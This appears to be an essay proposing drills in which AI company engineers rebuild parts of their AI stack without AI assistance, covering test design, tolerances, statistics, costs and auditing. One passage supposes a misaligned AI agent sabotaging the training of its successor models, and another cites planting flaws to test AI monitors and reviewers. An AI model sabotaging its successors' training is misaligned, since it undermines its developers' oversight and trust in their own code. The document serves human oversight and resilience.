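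Fully open projects can lose less know-how because they publish how they build their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. Marin, a project led from Stanford, also plans its experiments in public and keeps a record of the ones that fail. When Marin's developers scaled up the recipe for their 8-billion-parameter model to 32 billion, training became unstable, and they had to change part of the model's design during the run. Outsiders can read how they found the fault, while companies usually keep such details private.

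A company that lost its own training code could start from these open-model projects, much as Britain turned to American submarine designers. That would probably save months, but it would not recover the company's own methods. The projects' models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the projects do not maintain the software needed to serve hundreds of millions of users. Their developers can also use AI assistants, so their success does not show what developers could do without AI.

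Rebuilding software with AI can be very fast. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. The original had about 535,000 lines. Bun is part of an AI company's own stack, because Anthropic owns it and uses it in Claude Code.

The rewrite was fast because of AI, so it shows how a company could recover from losing almost anything except its models. It was also much easier than rebuilding a program from memory or from a description, because Claude could translate the complete original and check the result with the existing tests.

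The rewrite may have made it harder for engineers to repair the code later without Claude. If the new version is about as long as the old one, an engineer who can carefully read 500 lines an hour would need 134 eight-hour days to read it once. Some of what people learned from writing the old version by hand and working on it for years still applies, because the new version does the same job. But an engineer fixing the new version without Claude would be working on half a million lines that no person had written and perhaps no person had read in full.

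## Designing an unassisted rebuild test for an AI stack

The surest way to find out whether engineers could still build software like Bun without AI is to have some of them try. No AI company has published results from such a trial, and researchers who study automation at these companies have mostly proposed measuring other things.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the "detailed, ground-level understanding" they need to notice errors. They proposed 14 metrics, such as how researchers divide their time, how often AI-written work has defects, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. The metric closest to a reconstitution drill compares human teams, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. They rated it moderately feasible because skilled participants are expensive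 and organizers must prepare matching tasks. This comparison would measure how much AI helps with a set task, but none of the 14 metrics has staff rebuild part of their company's own system.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, suggested a more direct test of people in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They would plant flaws in AI agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends periodic unaided tasks for less experienced workers, to reveal whether AI is speeding up their learning or hiding a loss of skill.

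The nearest proposal is in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). An organization would switch off the automated checker its staff normally use and give them new cases that independent experts had already judged, some with planted errors. The same people would take a similar test with the checker on. The organizers would count false alarms as well as missed errors, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. This would measure unaided fault-finding well, but a reviewer who can recognize a faulty component may not be able to write a sound one.

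### The claim and the component

Organizers of a rebuild test should first write down the claim they want to check. A company might claim that any four engineers from its training group could, within six weeks and without AI, rewrite the code that spreads training across many processors, working from its design documents. A pass would support that claim, but not the claim that two engineers could do it, or that four could do it without the documents.

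The organizers also have to choose whether the team will restore, rebuild or re-derive a component. Ordinary recovery drills already cover restoring from a backup. Compiling and installing saved source code mainly tests the build instructions, and a script could do it every night. Withholding the code but providing the design documents is more useful, because the engineers then have to write the component again.

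A company is unlikely to lose every copy of its code, but it might stop trusting the code. Pistillo and colleagues describe how a misaligned AI agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could interfere with the training of its successors. A company that suspected this might not dare to run its training code. If a rebuild test withheld the design documents as well as the code, engineers would have to re-derive the component. This takes longer, but may be worth trying on one or two components with thin documentation.

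Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, list the typical work of research engineers. It includes writing code for experiments, watching over them, finding bugs, making programs more efficient, building simulated environments and preparing data. That work produces several kinds of component that a team could rebuild:

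| Component | What it does | How a judge could check the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Collects, filters and orders training text | The same input produces the same documents in the same order |
| Distributed training code | Spreads the training of one model across many processors | A small model learns about as well as with the original |
| Hardware kernels | Run heavily used calculations on a particular chip | Answers agree with a slow, simple program, and the speed is close to the original's |
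| Reinforcement learning environments | Give a model practice tasks and score its attempts | The old and new scoring programs give saved attempts the same marks |
| Inference server | Runs a finished model for its users | The model gives nearly the same answers and handles a set number of requests a second |

Some of these components now exist in quantities that people could not reproduce by hand. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments. A team could still test whether people understand how the environments work by rebuilding five of them, drawn at random.

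### What "unassisted" forbids

The permitted inputs for a rebuild would include processors, an operating system, a compiler, named versions of open-source libraries, and the design documents. Like the seed of a bootstrappable build, this list specifies what the team does not have to make. The list cannot exclude everything that AI helped to write. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026. The organizers should record which inputs came from AI, because a team that relies on them has not shown that it could replace them.

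The test can ban AI in several ways, each suited to a different emergency. Banning all AI models tests what people can do alone. Banning the company's own models but allowing competitors' suits an outage or a break-in at one company. Banning only current models suits a company that distrusts its newest systems but has kept an older one it trusts. Organizers should start with the total ban because it gives the clearest evidence of what people can do. If the team fails, organizers can repeat the test with an older model to see whether that would be enough.

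A total ban on AI is hard to enforce because so many tools include it. Code editors finish lines, search engines answer questions with AI summaries, and automated reviewers comment on new code. Agents may also monitor jobs on the computing cluster and restart any that fail. The organizers therefore need to give the team separate computers without internet access, saved copies of the permitted documents, and a part of the cluster where no agents run.

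Some components contain AI. Toner and colleagues report that companies use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. For these components, the test rules must specify whether the team may keep the model as part of the component or must find a way to do without it.

### Choosing the people

The organizers should draw names at random from everyone whose job covers that kind of work, because asking for volunteers would repeat METR's recruitment problem. They should decide in advance which excuses to accept, and report how many people they excused. Short notice makes the result more realistic, as in other surprise drills.

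Managers may want to choose the people who know the component best, but they can no longer identify them from the record of who wrote the code. Brett Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, points out that an engineer who approves an AI-written program may understand all of it or none of it, and the record would look the same. This undermines the truck factor, a popular measure of the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project, because the measure relies on authorship to show who understands the code.

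Whether the component's current owners may take part depends on what the company wants the test to show. If it wants to know what its present staff could do after an attack, it should include the owners in the draw. If it fears that a competitor might hire the whole team, it should exclude them and not let them answer questions.

The company should draw a second group of engineers from the same pool at the same time and give them the same task, but let them use AI. Comparing the groups shows how much of the difficulty comes from the missing AI and how much from the task itself. If the company's model was trained on the original code, it may reproduce parts of it from memory, and the assisted group would then be partly restoring the component rather than rebuilding it. The judge should therefore search that group's code for passages that match the original.

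### Leaks and the judge

Before the test, every participant should write down what they already know about the component, since some may have read the original code. The organizers should then block access to that code and, as in the Nth Country Experiment, require participants to ask questions in writing. Screen recording is also sensible, because many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after being told not to.

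Tests can leak their answers. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes a tool for rebuilding applications with AI agents, reports that rerunning a hidden test could reveal the expected answer because the error message contained it. A judge should therefore tell the team only whether it passed. The judge should also limit the number of attempts, because a faulty component may pass by luck. If a faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

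The judge should set the standard before the work starts, and should not have written the component, chosen the participants or managed anyone involved. Organizers could copy the rules of *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers. Each agent gets a fixed amount of computing and a fixed target, and an auditor grades the record of what the agent's programs did rather than the agent's own report. A human team should likewise hand over its working programs and logs, not a presentation about them.

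The team should also keep a dated record of its milestones, dead ends and questions. If the documents could not answer a question, the company needs to write down the answer, even if the team later passes.

### Why the results will not match bit for bit

Debian can check a rebuilt package by comparing two files, but this will not work for most of an AI stack because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits could add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 and get either 100 or 101. If it started with 100 and added each 0.4 separately, it would round 100.4 down to 100 both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then round 100.8 up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change their answers.

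Training a large model involves adding up numbers from thousands of processors. The order of addition can depend on which processor finishes first, and it can affect rounding, so two runs of the same program may differ slightly. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences grow. After many thousands of steps, the two models may contain quite different numbers but perform equally well. Inference has a similar problem because the server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group can affect rounding. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy, even if the server always picks the most likely next word.

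Engineers can often make a program repeat its results exactly by fixing the order of the additions and using the same chips and software, though this usually slows it down. This helps them find bugs, but it does not help a judge compare a rebuilt component with the original, because a new team will write its own code. That code will add numbers in a different order, so even a perfect rebuild will produce slightly different results. A test of exact equality is reasonable only for components that handle text and whole numbers, such as much of a data pipeline.

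For the others, the judge needs a tolerance. A common measure of training is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss curve shows how it falls during training. The judge can run the original component several times with different random starting numbers and see how much the curve varies between runs. The rebuilt component passes if its loss curve stays within a band somewhat wider than that variation.

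The band of acceptable losses needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a suspiciously low loss might mean that the rebuilt pipeline trained the model on evaluation text and the model is remembering answers. Models can often learn despite bugs, so a normal loss curve does not prove that the code is correct. The judge should also keep some checks secret, such as an evaluation score on new questions or a recovery after someone switches off a few processors mid-run.

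The test needs a separate threshold for speed, because training code that gives the right answer at a tenth of the original speed would stretch a three-month run to two and a half years. Requiring the full original speed would be too strict, since specialists may have spent years on the last few percent. A judge might accept 70 percent of the original speed.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company has 120 engineers working on an AI stack of 40 similarly sized components. It draws one component for the test, its distributed training code. Four engineers get six weeks to rewrite it without AI from its design documents. Another four get the same task with AI. Each team may use 64 processors.

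The judge trains a small model five times with the original code. The final loss averages 2.310 and ranges from 2.304 to 2.317, so the judge accepts a final loss between 2.290 and 2.330 from the rebuilt code, with similar limits at earlier points in training. The rebuilt code must also reach at least 70 percent of the original's speed.

The budget assumes that an engineer or judge costs $10,000 a week and a processor $3 an hour. It also assumes that the second team uses $600 of AI per person per day, roughly what the typical OpenAI researcher used in August 2026.

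| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams of four | 48 person-weeks | $480,000 |
| Organizers and judges | 14 person-weeks | $140,000 |
| Computing for the teams | 128 processors for six weeks | $387,000 |
| Five runs of the original | 64 processors for 24 hours each | $23,000 |
| AI for the assisted team | Four people for 30 days | $72,000 |
| Total | | $1,102,000 |

The unassisted team completes its first training run on day 11, but the loss is too high. The engineers spend six days suspecting the way they add up results across processors, but the fault is that every processor is reading the same part of the data. They fix this and reach the accepted loss on day 19, but at only 41 percent of the original speed. They pass on day 27 after reaching 72 percent, whereas the assisted team passes on day 6. By the time it passes, the unassisted team has asked 34 questions, nine of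 which the design documents could not answer.

The work therefore took 108 person-days without AI and 24 with it. If all 40 components were equally hard, rebuilding the stack without AI would take 4,320 person-days, or 36 working days for all 120 engineers. This is probably too low, because some components have to work before anyone can test others, and it assumes the engineers do nothing else. It still gives the company a first estimate to compare with its recovery time objective, when otherwise it would have had only its managers' guesses.

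### How much ten successes prove

A successful test shows only that one team rebuilt one component. To learn about the whole stack, the company has to draw components at random from a complete list and draw a new team for each.

If a company's staff rebuild all ten of ten randomly chosen components, the company can be 95 percent confident only that they could rebuild at least about 74 percent of its components. If they could rebuild only 74 percent, ten random tests would still all succeed about 5 percent of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. When all *n* tests succeed, the lower limit on that share is 0.05^(1/*n*). Thirty successes raise the limit to about 90 percent, and 59 raise it to 95 percent. If one of ten tests fails, the limit drops to about 61 percent.

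These figures assume a very long list of components. If the list has only 40, as in the invented company, each test covers a larger share of it, so the evidence is stronger. Ten successes would give 95 percent confidence that staff could rebuild at least 31 of the 40, and 30 successes would give the same confidence that they could rebuild at least 38.

Even 38 may be too few, because a stack can fail if a single component is missing. An AI company with a data pipeline, training code and kernels but no inference server cannot serve customers. A company should therefore always test the components that everything else needs, and choose randomly from the rest. It should report the two sets of results separately, because the formula applies only to the randomly chosen components.

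Whoever writes the list can also affect the result by dividing an easy component into ten small ones, which makes the average component easier. The list should therefore be final before anyone draws from it, and an outsider should check it.

### What a pass or a fail would show

Comparing the two groups helps to explain a single result, although one team of each kind leaves much to chance:

| Without AI | With AI | Most likely explanation |
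|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | People can do the work, and the times show how much slower they are |
| Fail | Pass | The staff depend on AI, or needed more time |
| Fail | Fail | The documents are poor, or the task was too hard for the time allowed |
| Pass | Fail | Chance, a stronger unassisted team, or an assisted team that trusted faulty code |

A team can pass the rebuild test without much understanding of the stack, because good design documents may explain every decision and open-source training code may give the engineers a version to adapt. That is enough for a company that only wants to be able to recover from a disaster, but it needs more evidence if it also wants to know whether its staff could notice sabotage or fix a new kind of fault.

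Brett Wheeler lists abilities that would be evidence of understanding, including predicting how a program will behave with inputs the engineer has not seen, finding the right place to make a change, and explaining why the designers made a particular choice. The judge could give the team two extra days to make its code run on twice as many processors, a change the documents do not cover. A team that had only copied the documented steps would probably struggle. Wheeler warns that people can pass comprehension tests without understanding, as students can in examinations, and that nobody has a reliable test for a whole system and the team that maintains it.

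After the drill, the company can also unlock the original code so that the team and the component's owners can compare the two versions for differences that affect the results. An unexplained line in the original that turns out to prevent a rare crash would be the software equivalent of FOGBANK's impurity, and the drill would have found it while the original still existed.

A fail is even harder to interpret, since a team may have run out of time. The judge should let a failing team continue for another two weeks and record any later pass separately. A team that had the right loss but was too slow is in a much better position than one that never got a model to train. Writing a program from a description is also hard for anyone. In *RECLAIM*, one AI agent succeeded 41 percent of the time when it could run the original researchers' code, but only 12 percent when it had to reimplement the method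 from the paper. People might show a similar drop even if they had never used AI.

Nobody has comparable scores from before companies adopted AI, so the first test can set a baseline but cannot show that skills have declined. Later tests would show a trend, although Chan and colleagues warn that results from different groups of people are hard to compare over time. Repeating some of the same components with new teams and the same judge would make the results easier to compare.

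### "AI will always be available"

The case for an expensive drill depends on long outages, such as those caused by suspected sabotage, a court order or a destructive attack. Short outages do not justify one, because engineers can wait a few hours. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) add in *Managing the Human Fallback* that people are also needed when AI is working but meets a problem outside its competence.

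A company should keep a trusted older model on its own machines, but it needs an inference server and hardware kernels to run that model. If the company distrusts those components too, people have to rebuild them before they can use the model. The best place to start testing is therefore the inference server and its kernels, much as recovery from a ransomware attack starts with the directory.

If staff wait to relearn skills until they need them, it may be too late, as an example from Gan and Gan shows. An organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 while it waits. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at about 1.37 (1 ÷ 0.9³). These numbers are illustrative, and the loss would be smaller if doing the work by hand during the emergency kept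 people in practice.

Gan and Gan's simulation gives both sides of this argument some support. Organizations with better automated checkers kept less human skill. The one with the best checker caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when it first failed. For the one with the weakest checker, the figures were 86.8 percent and 75 percent. Yet the best checker gave the lowest total cost, so letting some skill fade can be rational for an organization that bears the full cost of its mistakes. With the same checker, an organization that bore only 30 percent of that cost kept far less skill than one that bore all of it. An AI company's mistakes may harm many people outside it, so the amount of skill that suits the company may be too little for the public.

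### "Nobody misses writing assembly code"

Assembly code gives a processor its instructions one at a time. Most programmers stopped writing it once compilers could generate it for them, and the world got more and better software. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI as a similar change, and Chan and colleagues use the comparison to explain how AI might improve human oversight.

The comparison with compilers is a good argument against requiring every engineer to work without AI, but a weaker one against checking whether anyone can. A compiler translates a precise language by fixed rules, and people can check it against another compiler, whereas a coding agent works from a loose request, has to guess what the person left out, and may produce a different program each time. Chan and colleagues note that even compilers have rare bugs that cause subtle problems. These bugs are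 manageable partly because some people, including the engineers who write hardware kernels, still understand assembly well enough to find them.

People may also not notice what they have lost. In *Stack Underflow*, published in The New Atlantis, a software engineer describes handing colleagues' questions straight to an AI agent and recognizing the loss of hard-won skills only after taking a coding test. One engineer's story doesn't show how common this is, but it is a reason to use a test rather than a survey.

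### "It costs too much"

In the invented example, one test costs about $1.1 million with a comparison group and about $600,000 without one, so ten tests without the group would cost about $6 million and 30 about $18 million. These sums are small beside the cost of training a leading model, but salaries understate the real cost, because an engineer who normally directs several AI agents produces much less without them. That loss grows as the agents improve. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 agent-workdays for each human workday, compared with the 3.1 OpenAI reported earlier in the year.

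Ten unassisted tests would take 240 engineer-weeks, or just under 4 percent of the invented company's annual engineering time. A company could reduce this time by choosing smaller components or using the comparison group only once. It would learn less, but still more than from a tabletop exercise.

Testing also gives people some practice, though probably too little to preserve a skill. In a simulation described in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), working without AI one day in five left people with 92 percent more ability than in the baseline case, but still well below the level the study treated as resilient, which took two days in five to reach. Those figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has checked them against real workers. According to Gan and Gan, American nuclear regulators require a reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts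 each quarter to keep an active license. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. AI companies could set a similar minimum for a small group of specialists and use the rebuild test to check whether it is enough.

### "It exposes secrets"

A rebuild test gives confidential design documents to engineers who may not have seen them before, and perhaps to an outside judge. A company can reduce the risk of leaks by drawing the engineers only from people already cleared for similar work, and by keeping the judge on its premises and letting no copies leave the building. Some risk remains because the test is meant to teach engineers enough to rebuild a component, and they could then rebuild it for a competitor.

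Results are also sensitive, because attackers would learn from a published failure which component to target. A company could give the full results to its board and a government agency, and publish only the number of tests, passes and excused participants. This would protect most secrets, but outsiders would have to trust whoever had seen the details. Pistillo and colleagues illustrate the danger with the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, in which redactions hid most of the decisive evidence and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway.

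### Who could run the test

A company's own staff could run the first tests, and would learn from them even if outsiders never saw the results. But managers who want to pass can choose easy components, generous thresholds or their best people. Someone with no stake in the result should at least draw the components and participants, set the rules and judge the outcome.

Competitors have the best technical judgment for reviewing a rebuild test, as Los Alamos and Livermore did when they reviewed each other's warheads. But AI companies are commercial rivals and would be reluctant to show each other their training code. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR have experience with trials that restrict AI, and Chan and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help confirm what companies report. A government agency could compel access, but might have few engineers who can judge distributed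 training code.

Outside auditors will soon be available. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the companies had also set January dates for internal control standards and for reviews by their boards. The announced commitments do not mention whether staff can work without AI. The accord is a form of self-regulation with no legal force, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its commitments as "morally binding".

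The auditors' independence is also questionable because the companies will choose and pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors, and an auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) called for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The conflict of interest they describe is real, though both work for companies that sell such assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

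Auditors could do much of the work without knowing how to train a model. They could check the list of components, draw the names of the team, confirm that nobody had access to AI, and keep the log of questions. Technical judges from a university or a nonprofit could set the thresholds and examine the code. The companies' first standards of internal control are due by January 31, 2027. A company could use them to commit to one unassisted rebuild of its inference server during the year, with the auditor choosing the team and the date.
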